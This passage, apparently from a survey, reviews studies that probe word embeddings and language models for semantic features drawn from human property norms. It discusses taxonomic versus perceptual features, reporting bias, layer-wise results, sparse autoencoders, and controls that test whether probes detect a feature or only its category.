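| a fruit | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| a bird | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| clothing | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
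| a weapon | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| is dangerous | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| is small | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| is round | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| is yellow | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| is white | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Average of all 7 taxonomic | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 13 attributive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A shortage of examples can't explain the gap, because the attributive features had more positive concepts on average (61 against 42). Answering "yes" for every concept would give a feature with 61 positives an F1 of about 0.20, and the best average, 0.37, is not much better. Other kinds of classifier gave lower scores but showed the same gap.

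Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that a taxonomic feature, such as being an animal, is easy to predict because the things that have it share many other features. Animals usually have legs and mouths and make sounds. Text may reflect each of these facts only weakly, but together they set animals apart. An attributive feature, such as being white, can belong to things with little else in common, such as swans and houses. To check this, they averaged each feature's five strongest correlations with other features in the norms. The result was 0.62 for taxonomic features and 0.32 for attributive ones.

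If that is right, how well a probe predicts a feature depends less on whether the feature is labelled "attributive" than on whether the things that have it resemble each other in other ways. A probe would presumably have predicted *has feathers* about as well as *a bird* if Rubinstein and colleagues had kept that feature. Their score of 0.37 covers features that cut across categories, and it would have been higher if they had included the features they dropped.

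### Are perceptual features worse off?

Lucy and Gauthier divided the features differently, because they wanted to know whether embeddings lack information about how things look, sound, feel and taste. In a pilot on the McRae norms, perceptual features seemed harder to read from the embeddings than taxonomic and functional ones. They then tested whether this was also true of the CSLB norms.

The gap appeared in two of the three sets of embeddings. With GloVe trained on 840 billion tokens of web pages from Common Crawl, the median F1 was higher for taxonomic and functional features than for perceptual ones, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference was 7.7 to 24.0 points. With word2vec trained on 100 billion tokens of news, the interval was 7.1 to 20.6. The gap did not appear with GloVe trained on 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire, where the interval was −1.3 to 15.7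 and functional features scored far below perceptual ones on average. This set was trained on by far the least text, so learning what things are for may take more text.

Scores also varied widely within each type. Among visual features, *has whiskers* and *has a shell* scored above 50, while *is triangular* and *is curved* scored below it. Among taxonomic features, *is a boat* and *is a tool* scored above 50, while *is an ingredient* and *is a vessel* scored below it. This fits Rubinstein and colleagues' explanation, since animals with whiskers have a lot in common, while ingredients have less in common even though they form a category.

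Encyclopaedic features had the lowest median by a wide margin in all three sets of embeddings. Lucy and Gauthier left them out of the formal test because the CSLB category mixes facts with features such as *is fresh* and *is filling*. Still, the low scores are evidence against the view that embeddings lack only sensory experience. *Is collectable* and *is powerful* both scored below 50, although text alone can convey, for example, that people collect stamps.

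Features that were hard to predict from GloVe were usually hard to predict from word2vec too. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.83, which is surprising because the algorithms and their training text differ. Lucy and Gauthier suggest two explanations. The column for a feature in the norms may be noisy or leave out concepts that have the feature, in which case no embedding could match it. Or the problem may be learning from word co-occurrence, which both methods do. Lucy and Gauthier couldn't distinguish between these explanations with such small datasets. They also think the norms may have made embeddings look worse than they are on every type of feature, because participants list only what comes to mind.

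They also grouped the concepts into forty domains, some of which scored much lower than others. The median score was 82 for books, menus and other printed things, 78 for weapons, and 61 for a group that included bread, cheese, jam and glue. But the grouping used the scores, because two concepts counted as closer if their features were about equally easy to predict. The scores within each domain are therefore similar partly because of how the domains were made.

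### What writers leave out

A common explanation for missing features is reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what their readers already know. Someone writing a recipe that uses ripe bananas won't mention that they are yellow, but has more reason to mention the colour of a green one. How often a property appears in text is therefore a poor guide to how common it is in the world, and a model trained only on text learns from the properties that writers thought worth mentioning.

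The property-listing task, by contrast, asks people to write down the obvious. Lucy and Gauthier chose norms as their standard partly because some of the listed features may be obvious to people but hard to find in text. Rubinstein and colleagues similarly conclude that text contains at most a very weak signal of attributive information. Their scores for individual features loosely fit the idea that people rarely write down the obvious. The best-predicted attributive feature was *is dangerous*, which people have reason to write about, and colours were among the worst predicted.

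But a model can learn something related to bananas being yellow without reading that they are, because how people use the word *banana* depends on what bananas are like. How much of this information a probe can recover depends on the model as well as on the text. Neither of these two studies measured how often writers mention each feature, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to reporting bias.

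### Mapping embeddings to rated dimensions

Two studies replaced listed features with the ratings by Binder and colleagues, which score 535 words on 65 dimensions of experience. In *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, Utsumi (2018) trained a mapping from static embeddings to all 65 ratings, leaving out one word at a time for testing. The best combination was word2vec, trained on a varied corpus of American English, and a small neural network as the mapping. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with people's ratings. A linear mapping reached 0.60.

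Changing the type of embedding, the corpus or the mapping raised or lowered the correlations overall but hardly changed which dimensions had the highest. In the best combination, the dimensions for causation, thought, social life and attention generally had correlations above 0.7. Those for the senses, movement, space and time were mostly lower. The emotional dimensions also had lower correlations than Utsumi expected, given how well software can detect positive and negative sentiment in text.

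Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, repeated the exercise with eight kinds of static embedding and two contextual models, ELMo and BERT. They got one embedding per word from the contextual models by averaging over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences, and used partial least squares regression with thirty shared dimensions. The average correlation per dimension was 0.77 for BERT and 0.76 for ELMo, but a dependency-based version of word2vec also reached 0.77. GloVe had the lowest, at 0.69.

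The ratings predicted from BERT's embeddings were closest to the right word's real ratings for 30 percent of words, compared with 23 percent for the dependency-based word2vec. But the contextual and static embeddings did not noticeably differ in the kinds of dimension they captured. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that the advantage of contextual models is in tracking how a word's meaning changes from one sentence to the next. Their comparison may have put those models at a disadvantage because it used embeddings from the last layer. Oneata and colleagues got much better results from the lower layers of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT.

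Thought, causation and social life were again the easiest to read, and space and time were hard. Emotion and several visual dimensions could be read fairly well this time, including the dimensions for whether a thing has a characteristic colour and whether it has a characteristic shape.

That last result is compatible with the poor scores for *is yellow* and *is white* because the two kinds of data measure different things. Utsumi points out that the ratings record how much an attribute matters to a word, often without recording its value. Lemons and tomatoes can both get a high rating for colour, so a mapping could predict both ratings correctly without distinguishing yellow from red.

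The choice of words probably also matters. The McRae norms cover only concrete objects, while Binder's words include abstract nouns, verbs and adjectives. In such a mixed set, a mapping can predict ratings for shape or texture fairly well just by separating concrete words from abstract ones, which embeddings do easily. In another test by Chersoni and colleagues, classifiers trained on any of their word2vec, GloVe or FastText embeddings (FastText is a word2vec variant that also uses parts of words) sorted concrete from abstract nouns without error, which supports this suspicion.

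They then retrained the classifiers on predicted ratings to see which dimensions each one relied on. For telling concrete nouns from abstract ones, the top five were shape, vision, weight, texture and touch. For telling animate nouns from inanimate ones, they were face, body, human, speech and the movement of living things. This is useful because a probe's accuracy alone reveals little about which features it uses.

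### Layer by layer

Derby, Miller and Devereux (2021) returned to property norms to test whether contextual models encode more of the listed features. In *Representation and Pre-Activation of Lexical-Semantic Knowledge in Neural Language Models*, they trained probes for the CSLB features on every layer of two models that predict the next word. One was a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters and 24 layers. The other was a two-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a running summary as it goes.

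They collected up to 500 sentences for each word and took two embeddings from each sentence, one from just before the model read the word and one from just after. They then averaged each kind of embedding across the sentences. The table gives average F1 scores multiplied by 100. The GPT-2 scores come from the best layer for each type of feature, and the LSTM scores come from its second layer.

| Embedding | Taxonomic | Visual | Other senses | Functional | Encyclopaedic |
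|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, before the word | 47.8 | 32.7 | 33.4 | 30.2 | 26.4 |
| LSTM, after the word | 62.8 | 39.3 | 40.0 | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| GPT-2, before the word | 52.0 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 35.3 | 30.9 |
| GPT-2, after the word | 62.8 | 42.5 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 37.7 |

After the word, the two models have the same score for taxonomic features, and GPT-2 is three to four points ahead on everything else. The gap between taxonomic and visual features is therefore smaller for GPT-2, at 20.3 points compared with 23.5 for the other model. Derby and colleagues take this as a sign that models like GPT-2 are closing the gap. This is modest evidence, especially since choosing the best of 24 layers gives GPT-2 a small advantage. The identical taxonomic scores might also mean that both models are near the limit set by errors in the norms, which was one of Lucy and Gauthier's two interpretations.

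Even before GPT-2 has processed *banana*, the probes recover a surprisingly large share of what they recover afterwards, in fact most of it. This is partly because a model has to encode some information about what could come next in order to predict it. Averaging probably helps too. Many words could follow a single context, but an average over hundreds of contexts in which people wrote *banana* summarizes how the word is used, much like a static embedding.

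Even within GPT-2, the best layer depends on the test. For listed features, the best layers were the 21st and the 23rd, and performance dropped sharply in the last. When Derby and colleagues instead compared the similarity of GPT-2's embeddings with people's similarity ratings, the best layers were between the 2nd and the 8th.

Tikhomirova and Wulff looked for a more general pattern in ten models. Five were encoders, which see the whole sentence at once, as BERT does. The other five were decoders, which read from left to right like GPT-2 but are far larger, with 14 to 32 billion parameters. Their 58 measures include ratings, reaction times and word frequencies, but no listed properties. To locate each measure in a network of L layers, they calculated a centre of mass,

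COM = Σ (ℓ/L) ΔSₗ / Σ ΔSₗ,

where ΔSₗ is the selectivity at layer ℓ minus the selectivity at the worst layer. A value near 0 means that the information is easiest to read near the input, and a value near 1 near the output.

The order was similar in all the models. Frequency and other facts about how people use a word came earlier in the network, and concreteness, emotion and social meaning came later. The rank correlation between any two models' orders was above 0.30, and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. But the differences in depth are easy to exaggerate, because with embeddings taken from sentences, selectivity stayed at 80 to 90 percent of its peak through much of the network.

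Fewer than one percent of the decoders' best results came from the last fifth of their layers, whereas GPT-2's best layers for listed features were almost all in its last fifth. The two studies used different models and different kinds of data, and it isn't clear which difference causes the disagreement. Tikhomirova and Wulff caution that a low score in a late layer doesn't mean the information is gone, since a linear probe detects only information in a simple form.

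### Reading a word in its sentence

Averaging a word's contextual embeddings over sentences discards how they vary with context. In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) kept this information by training a mapping on whole words and then applying it to single occurrences. For each word in the norms, they collected up to 200 occurrences from a corpus of British English, took the word's embeddings from BERT's eighth layer, and sorted them into five clusters that roughly correspond to different uses of the word. They then used partial least squares regression to map each cluster's average to the word's row in the norms. The trained mapping predicts a value for every feature from the embedding of a word in any sentence.

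One of their examples is the odd English pattern in *a beautiful three days*, with a singular *a* before a plural noun. Linguists have noticed that this pattern treats the three days as one measured stretch. You can say that a pianist played *five boring songs* with a good one in between, but *a boring five songs* sounds wrong there.

To see whether BERT's embeddings reflect this, Chronis and colleagues took 1,000 sentences with the pattern and rewrote each in the ordinary order (*three beautiful days*). They mapped the noun's embedding from each version to Buchanan and colleagues' features, each a single root word, and compared the predictions. The five features that rose most in the unusual pattern were *measure*, *one*, *green*, *unit* and *grow*. Those that rose most in the ordinary order were *animal*, *leg*, *child*, *human* and *please*. For *meals*, the predicted value of *measure*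 was 0.18 in "They consumed an ugly five meals" and 0.05 with *five ugly meals*.

The linguists' account would predict *measure*, *one* and *unit*. The two versions have the same noun and nearly the same words, so the difference must come from the arrangement. However, *green* and *grow* have no obvious connection with that account, and they show how noisy such a list is. Chronis and colleagues acknowledge that with so many steps between the embedding and the result, nobody can be certain which effects come from the model and which from the probe.

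The method is also hard to test, because nobody has collected norms for words in particular sentences. The closest substitute is a set of twenty ambiguous names in the McRae norms, such as *hose*, which have a separate feature list for each meaning. Chronis and colleagues trained the mapping without these words and then applied it to sentences that used one meaning or the other. The predictions scored 0.50, which is good for this task, on a measure that equals 1 when every listed feature ranks above all the others.

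The choice of norms limits what the method can describe. For *fire* in the sense of gunfire, the most distinctive McRae features included *a weapon*, *used for killing* and *is loud*. For figurative uses, they included *has legs* and *is hard*, which make no sense. All of McRae's concepts are concrete objects, so the mapping had no suitable features for figurative uses.

### Larger language models

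Newer models encode more of the listed features than static embeddings do. With a good extraction method, Gemma clearly beat GloVe in the comparison by Oneata and colleagues. Both learned from text alone, so reporting bias can't fully explain GloVe's lower score. Some of the information GloVe missed must be present in ordinary written text, even if Gemma also trained on far more of it.

Similarity judgements support the same conclusion. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the language model LLaMA3-70B descriptions instead of words, which can be ambiguous. The model was given example descriptions paired with words, then a new description, such as one of a round glowing object in the night sky, and had to supply the word. With 24 examples, it gave the exact word 89 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues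 took the concept's embedding from the model's internal state at the point where it supplied the word. The similarities between these embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for FastText. The embeddings also matched people's choice of the odd one out of three pictured objects 52 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for FastText and 33 percent for guessing. These results show that the embeddings arrange concepts much as people do, but not which features determine the arrangement.

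Researchers can also ask a large model about a feature directly. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) compares this approach with a regression on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, using ratings of how concrete a noun is. The regression consistently agreed better with people's ratings than the number the model wrote in reply. The internal state clearly contains this information, but the comparison favours the regression, which was trained on human ratings and could learn how people use the scale.

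Features can have overlapping directions even when predictions improve. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* compares the directions for scales such as soft to hard and beautiful to ugly with people's ratings of words on those scales. When two directions are close, people's ratings on the two scales tend to correlate. Pushing a word's internal representation along one direction also changed the model's ratings of that word on other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the directions. A probe for one feature will therefore usually respond to others too.

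### Looking for single units

All of these methods start with a feature that people named and look for it in the model. A sparse autoencoder starts with the model. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activations from a long list of units, only a few of which may be active at once. For an activation x, it computes

f(x) = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂), x̂ = W₂ f(x) + b₁,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x), so the network has to rebuild x accurately while keeping the total activity of its units low. The hope is that each unit will come to stand for something a person can recognize.

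A unit that is active for *dog*, *cat* and *bear* but not for *car* resembles the *has fur* column in the norms, and researchers could compare the two directly. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) did something similar with ratings instead of listed properties. They searched two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, for units that track dimensions such as taste, emotion and social life.

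Chlapanis and colleagues first collected 425 nouns classed as sensory, emotional, social or abstract in existing rating norms. They had another model write ten sentences ending in each noun, removed the noun, and recorded which units were active when Gemma was about to supply it. They kept as candidates the units that responded to at least five nouns of one kind. They then prompted Gemma to list properties of a word, measured how active each candidate was, and compared this activity with people's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 dimensions.

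For most dimensions, the best unit had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the ratings. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time, as they were for BERT. Picking the best of many candidates inflates a correlation, but with 751 nouns, chance alone would rarely produce one above 0.2. When the team forced a unit to be highly active in the smaller model, the model's output changed in the expected direction. Activating the social unit raised the share of social properties in Gemma's lists by 14.7 percentage points, and activating the sensory unit raised the share of sensory and movement properties by 5.3 points. Some units were also active for words outside their dimension. The team calls this part of the work exploratory. A unit for general sensory experience is also much broader than one for *has whiskers*.

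*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) makes minor use of McRae's norms. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort tens of thousands of units from GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B into types, such as semantic and syntactic. The semantic units alone predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories almost as well as the best full set. To relate the semantic units to brain regions, the team divided them into five groups, such as units for emotion and units for places. They also grouped the units in two other ways, one of which used McRae's norms, to check that the result didn't depend on the first grouping.

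Relying on a language model to label units is risky. When human annotators checked the units that GPT-4 had called semantic, they rejected 11 percent of the labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a unit that scores 0.989 at separating Italian places from others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other units did well on a task but seemed unrelated to its subject. A column of norms would be a useful check on such labels because it lists the things that a unit for that column's feature should respond to.

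*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tests whether the active units for a word form a list of its features, like a row in the norms, by measuring how many active units different inputs share. This overlap matched the way people organize concepts less well than cosine similarity did. Controlled changes to a text's meaning also did not produce corresponding changes in the set of active units.

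## Does a probe find the feature or only the category?

A probe can score well on *has wheels* without detecting wheels. Most things with wheels are vehicles, and embeddings separate vehicles from everything else very well, so a probe that recognizes vehicles will usually be right about wheels.

Suppose a set of norms has 100 concepts, 20 of which are vehicles. Sixteen of the vehicles have wheels, and four, such as a sledge and a canoe, do not. The only other concepts with wheels are an office chair and a suitcase. A probe that has learned only to recognize vehicles picks out all 20, of which 16 have wheels, so its precision is 0.80. It finds 16 of the 18 concepts with wheels, so its recall is 0.89. Its F1 is therefore 0.84, about what Rubinstein and colleagues got for *a bird*, even though the probe gives the same answer for a sledge as for a car.

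Training does little to prevent this. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a linear probe can rely on correlated information even when information about the feature itself (which they call the concept) would be enough for perfect accuracy. A toy version of their argument uses embeddings of two numbers. The first is 1 for things with wheels and −1 for things without, and the second is 1 for vehicles and −1 for everything else. A car is at (1, 1) and a banana is at (−1, −1).

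The proof concerns probes that maximize the margin between positives and negatives. The car and the banana are each at a distance of 1 from a boundary that uses only the first number, and √2 (about 1.41) from one that uses both numbers equally, so the probe learns the second boundary. A sledge, at (−1, 1), falls exactly on it. But if the training data include the sledge as a negative, the boundary with the widest margin uses only the first number. Logistic regression approaches the same solutions if the classes are separable and it trains for long enough with no penalty on large weights.

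Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured a similar effect in an image network. They trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, in photographs. For each kind, they trained a second probe to recognize photographs that the first had wrongly labelled as containing the object. The second probes were trained without any examples of the real object but still detected it with an average accuracy of 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the original probes and 50 percent for guessing.

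### Building verified negatives

The sledge can only help if someone has labelled it correctly, and the norms often lack such labels. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, first tried treating a concept as a negative example of a feature if the CSLB norms did not list that feature for it. This made *falcon* a negative example of *is an animal*, because people had listed *is a bird* instead. Sommerauer (2022), in the doctoral thesis *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, found that 20 of the 36 birds in these norms, including the duck and the eagle, lacked *has two legs*.

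Sommerauer and Fokkens therefore built sets of verified negatives, concepts that people have confirmed lack a feature. They inferred some of these from features already in the norms, which could settle many of the missing entries, and checked the results by hand. For example, every bird is an animal, and food almost certainly has no wheels. But this method mostly produces easy negatives. If the things without wheels are all foods, animals and plants, a probe can pick out the things with wheels just by recognizing vehicles.

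For harder cases, Sommerauer and Fokkens asked crowd workers whether a feature applied to a word, with "yes", "mostly", "possibly" and "no" as the possible answers. The workers judged pairs that at least one of the classifiers had apparently got wrong, along with words similar to known positives. For *has wheels*, Sommerauer and Fokkens searched for words near *car*, *sledge* and *ship*. They counted "yes" and "mostly" as positive and "no" as negative, and left out "possibly".

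Even a careful check leaves some labels open to dispute. Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2020), in *Would you describe a leopard as yellow?*, had ten crowd workers judge each of a large set of statements linking a feature to a concept. The researchers then labelled 154 of the statements themselves, deliberately including contested ones, and could not agree on 23 even after discussion.

### Classifiers against nearest neighbours

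Sommerauer and Fokkens used the new labels to test static word2vec embeddings. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, leaving out one word at a time for testing. For comparison, they averaged the embeddings of the positive training words and labelled the words nearest to this average, or centroid, as positive. They tried between 100 and 1,000 neighbours and kept the best number for each feature.

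The centroid method can use only overall similarity, so when the classifiers did much better than it, Sommerauer and Fokkens took this as a sign that the embeddings encode the feature itself. If both methods did well, similarity could explain the result, and if both did badly, the feature was probably missing from the embeddings.

The table gives F1 scores for seven features. The last column is the score for answering "yes" to every word, which can be calculated from the numbers of positives and negatives.

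| Feature | Positives, negatives | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | Neural network (better run) | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is used in cooking | 142, 61 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| has wheels | 79, 349 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| is dangerous | 177, 104 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| is made of wood | 87, 282 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| is black | 42, 89 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
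| is red | 29, 80 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| is yellow | 24, 68 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted that embeddings would encode features that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous, but not colours or materials. Most of the scores seemed consistent with this. *Is dangerous* was the most interesting case because dangerous things are so varied. The classifiers labelled *rhinoceros* as dangerous, but not *giraffe* or *zebra*. They also labelled *cocaine* as dangerous, although it was far from the centroid, and the neural network correctly labelled *screwdriver* and *imitation pistol* as not dangerous.

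However, the comparison with nearest neighbours is weaker evidence than it seems. A single centroid can't represent a scattered group, so its score of 0.58 for *is dangerous* is lower than always answering "yes" would get. A classifier could beat the centroid by recognizing several categories, such as firearms, predators and hard drugs, without finding anything they share. The score of 0.88 is also only 0.11 higher than always answering "yes" would get. The same margin is 0.12 for *is red*, which supposedly failed, and 0.23 for *is yellow* with the neural network.

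*Is made of wood* and *is black* were predicted to score low, but both scored well. Sommerauer and Fokkens attributed this to the choice of examples. Many of the negatives for *is made of wood* were animals and foods, and many of the positives for *is black* were animals, so a classifier could do well by recognizing those categories. The explanation is convincing, but recognizing categories can also produce high scores where high scores were predicted.

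Three features had enough crowd judgements to repeat the test without the examples obtained by implication. Logistic regression's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for *is dangerous*, from 0.97 to 0.94 for *is found in seas* and from 0.83 to 0.82 for *does kill*, so the easy negatives had not inflated these scores much. But weapons still dominated the positives for *is dangerous* and *does kill*, and *is made of wood* and *is black* had too few judgements to repeat the test.

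Another test used words that name both an animal and a food, such as *chicken* and *turkey*. The classifiers had trained on words with only one of these meanings. If they had learned two separate features, they should have labeled *chicken* as both an animal and a food. Instead, they detected only the predominant meaning of each word. Logistic regression scored 0.88 for *is an animal* but 0.36 for *is food*. This looks much more like sorting words into categories than detecting features.

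### Harder examples

In *Towards interpretable, data-derived distributional meaning representations for reasoning*, Sommerauer, Fokkens and Vossen (2019) proposed a dataset in which overall similarity would not easily separate the positives from the negatives. For *flies*, it would include *seagull* as a positive and *penguin* as a negative. Sommerauer's thesis uses the finished version, which has 21 features. Where possible, the positives come from many categories and the negatives resemble them.

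The thesis adds a control task based on similarity alone. Sommerauer picked a random word, found its nearest neighbour, then the nearest neighbour of that word, and continued until the chain had as many words as the feature had positive examples. A probe then had to separate the chain from the remaining words. With embeddings trained on Wikipedia, probes had an average F1 of about 0.76 on these arbitrary groups, compared with 0.57 when random numbers replaced the embeddings. Each F1 score is an average over the positive and negative classes, weighted by the number of words in each. A probe can therefore get a respectable score on a group of words that have no particular feature in common.

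Seven of the 21 features, including *flies*, *has wheels* and *is used in cooking*, had positive selectivity against this control in all three sets of embeddings tested. For *is dangerous*, selectivity was positive with the Wikipedia embeddings but negative with the Google News embeddings, which the 2018 study had used. However, this control is harsh because the words in a chain resemble each other by design, while Sommerauer chose varied positives for the real features, so negative selectivity doesn't show that a feature is missing.

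A more revealing test used words whose nearest neighbour in the training data had the opposite label. For the feature *flies*, the nearest training word to *duck* was *rabbit*, and the probe misclassified *duck* as not flying. The table shows how many words the probes classified correctly with the Wikipedia embeddings.

| Feature | Nearest training word has the opposite label | Nearest training word has the same label |
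|---|---|---|
| has wheels | 3 of 6 | 30 of 32 |
| is dangerous | 7 of 14 | 27 of 28 |
| flies | 5 of 12 | 33 of 36 |
| is red | 16 of 29 | 28 of 31 |
| is used in cooking | 14 of 16 | 40 of 46 |
| All 21 features | 132 of 267 (49%) | 641 of 716 (90%) |

Overall, the probes were about as accurate on these words as a coin toss, though the numbers for single features are very small. *Is used in cooking* is an exception, but Sommerauer warns that its positives and negatives may also differ in how common the words are. The probes did more than copy the label of the nearest word, which would have scored zero in the first column. For example, they correctly classified *turtle* as not dangerous although its nearest training word was *alligator*.

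Any imperfect probe will do worse on difficult cases, so Sommerauer repeated the test with a property that embeddings are known to encode. The positive examples were words for women, such as *nun* and *actress*, and the datasets matched those for the features in size and balance. These probes correctly classified 81 percent of the words whose nearest training word had the opposite label. Small datasets alone therefore don't explain the poor results for listed features.

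Sommerauer also searched the embeddings' training text for the nearby words that best separated positives from negatives. For *is dangerous* in a news corpus, 23 of these words expressed or implied danger, while 104 named other dangerous things or related topics. Most of the rest were unrelated to danger. An embedding trained on this text would learn more about which things belong together than about danger itself.

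The thesis concludes that the probes probably learned fine-grained categories, revising the more hopeful interpretation in the 2018 study. Oneata and colleagues still cite the 2018 study as evidence that embeddings reliably encode the feature *is dangerous*.

### What each control can rule out

Verified negatives from the same category test whether a probe has learned more than that category, but F1 is a poor score for this test. In the invented example, the vehicle detector outputs "yes" for all twenty vehicles and gets an F1 of 0.89, higher than before. A better score is the average of the accuracy on things with the feature and the accuracy on things without it. The detector is right about all the wheeled vehicles and none of the others, so its average is 50 percent.

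A probe that passes this test could still rely on a narrower category, such as road vehicles, but choosing negatives by similarity makes this harder. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) gives some indication of how much the choice of negatives matters, although it tests whether models can name pictured objects rather than whether they encode features. Models asked whether a picture showed a particular thing did slightly worse when the wrong answers came from the same category as the right one, and worst when they were chosen for their similarity to it.

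Another control is to test the probe on positives outside the main category. The vehicle detector would miss both the office chair and the suitcase. A probe that found them would not be recognizing only vehicles, but it might still be recognizing vehicles, office furniture and luggage separately. The classifiers' success with *cocaine* is weak evidence for the same reason, because other drugs were among the dangerous things in the dataset. There are also usually few such cases to test. The crowd-only set for *is dangerous* had two words resembling diseases.

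Holding out whole categories can test whether a probe has found the feature or only the category. A researcher could remove every vehicle from the training data and then test whether the probe separates vehicles with wheels from those without. Success would be strong evidence that the probe found the feature, since it could not have learned from the labels of other vehicles. Failure would be harder to interpret, because embeddings may encode the wheels of a chair and the wheels of a car differently. The method also needs enough positive examples outside the held-out category, and hardly anything except birds is labeled *has feathers*.

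A study that holds out "categories" may be holding out only single concepts, which is a weaker test. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), a category is one kind of object, shown in twelve pictures. Keeping all twelve on the same side of the split stops a probe from recognizing an object it trained on, but closely related objects can remain in the training data. Oneata and colleagues likewise hold out single concepts. Sommerauer and Fokkens planned to separate broader categories in future work, but the neighbours in the thesis, such as *duck* and *rabbit*, show that animals were still in both the training and the test data.

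The simplest control is a second probe that gets only the category label. In the invented example, this probe would score 0.84, and only a higher score from the embedding probe would suggest that the embeddings add something. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* includes a similar comparison. Raters judged whether each dimension along which vision models arrange objects was semantic, visual or both. Each dimension was then predicted from BERT embeddings of the objects' names and, separately, from the objects' positions in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories. Prediction quality separated the semantic dimensions from the purely visual ones about equally well with BERT (0.79) and WordNet (0.82), where 0.5 is chance, so category information was enough to match the embeddings.

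The result of this control depends on how narrow the labels are. A probe that gets *road vehicle*, *boat* and *sledge* instead of *vehicle* would make few mistakes about wheels. If the labels are narrow enough, every concept is its own category and the comparison is meaningless. Researchers therefore need to say which level of category they have ruled out.

### Do people use the category too?

A probe that relies on categories is not necessarily wrong, since category membership may be part of how people know that a truck has wheels. People who learn that an unfamiliar machine is a vehicle will probably expect it to have wheels. This is an example of property inheritance, the tendency to extend what one learns about a category, such as birds, to its members, such as sparrows. Psychologists disagree about whether property inheritance depends on stored categories or on similarity. *Characterizing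 the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) reports that both affect such inferences in language models.

This is a good defence for typical members of a category, but people also know the exceptions, such as that a sledge has runners and a penguin can't fly. Sommerauer's probes did badly on words where similarity suggested the wrong answer, which are the cases that test this kind of knowledge. Their scores therefore support the claim that embeddings contain enough information to guess many features, but not that they encode each feature separately.

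Semantic projection provides better evidence that static embeddings contain more than broad categories. Grand and colleagues used it to order things within a single category, such as animals by size, so membership in that category could not explain the order. The method uses no training labels, so it could not have learned narrower categories from them. Groups within the category may still have helped produce the order, since insects are small and whales are large.

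Gemma, a large language model, scored higher than GloVe in the tests by Oneata and colleagues. This could be because Gemma encodes features more directly or because it sorts things into finer categories. Related concepts appeared in both the training and the test data, so the scores don't show which explanation is right.

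## Do language models use the features when they judge sentences?

Even when a probe finds a feature, and not just a category, it shows only that a model's embeddings contain information about the feature, not that the model uses it. Researchers fit the probe's weights to human labels, but the model's later layers have their own weights and may not use the same information. For example, a probe might recover from the embedding of *banana* that bananas are yellow, while the model still gives *green* a higher probability than *yellow* after "Most bananas are". Conversely, a model may rely on information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

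Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, point out that probes also cannot distinguish features that belong to exactly the same concepts in the norms. In the version that *COMPS* uses, being an animal, being able to breathe and being able to grow are three such features. Probes for them train on identical labels and get identical scores, even if the model treats the features very differently. A sentence avoids this problem because it can state one feature in words.

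Researchers have therefore tested features in two other ways. In behavioural tests, they give a model text about a concept and measure what it predicts. In causal tests, they change the model's internal activations and check whether its answers change, as Chlapanis and colleagues did when they forced a unit for social meaning to be active. Behavioural tests give better evidence than probes do that a model uses a feature, but they don't show how the model arrived at its prediction.

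### Filling in a blank

BERT was trained largely to predict hidden words, so a simple behavioural test is to hide an adjective and see what BERT predicts. Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) did this in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* for the 509 McRae concepts whose features include adjectives, with an average of about three adjectives per concept. They put each noun into eleven sentence frames, such as "A balloon is …", "Balloons are usually …" and "Most balloons are …". They counted a noun as correct if BERT's ten most probable words included at least one of its listed adjectives.

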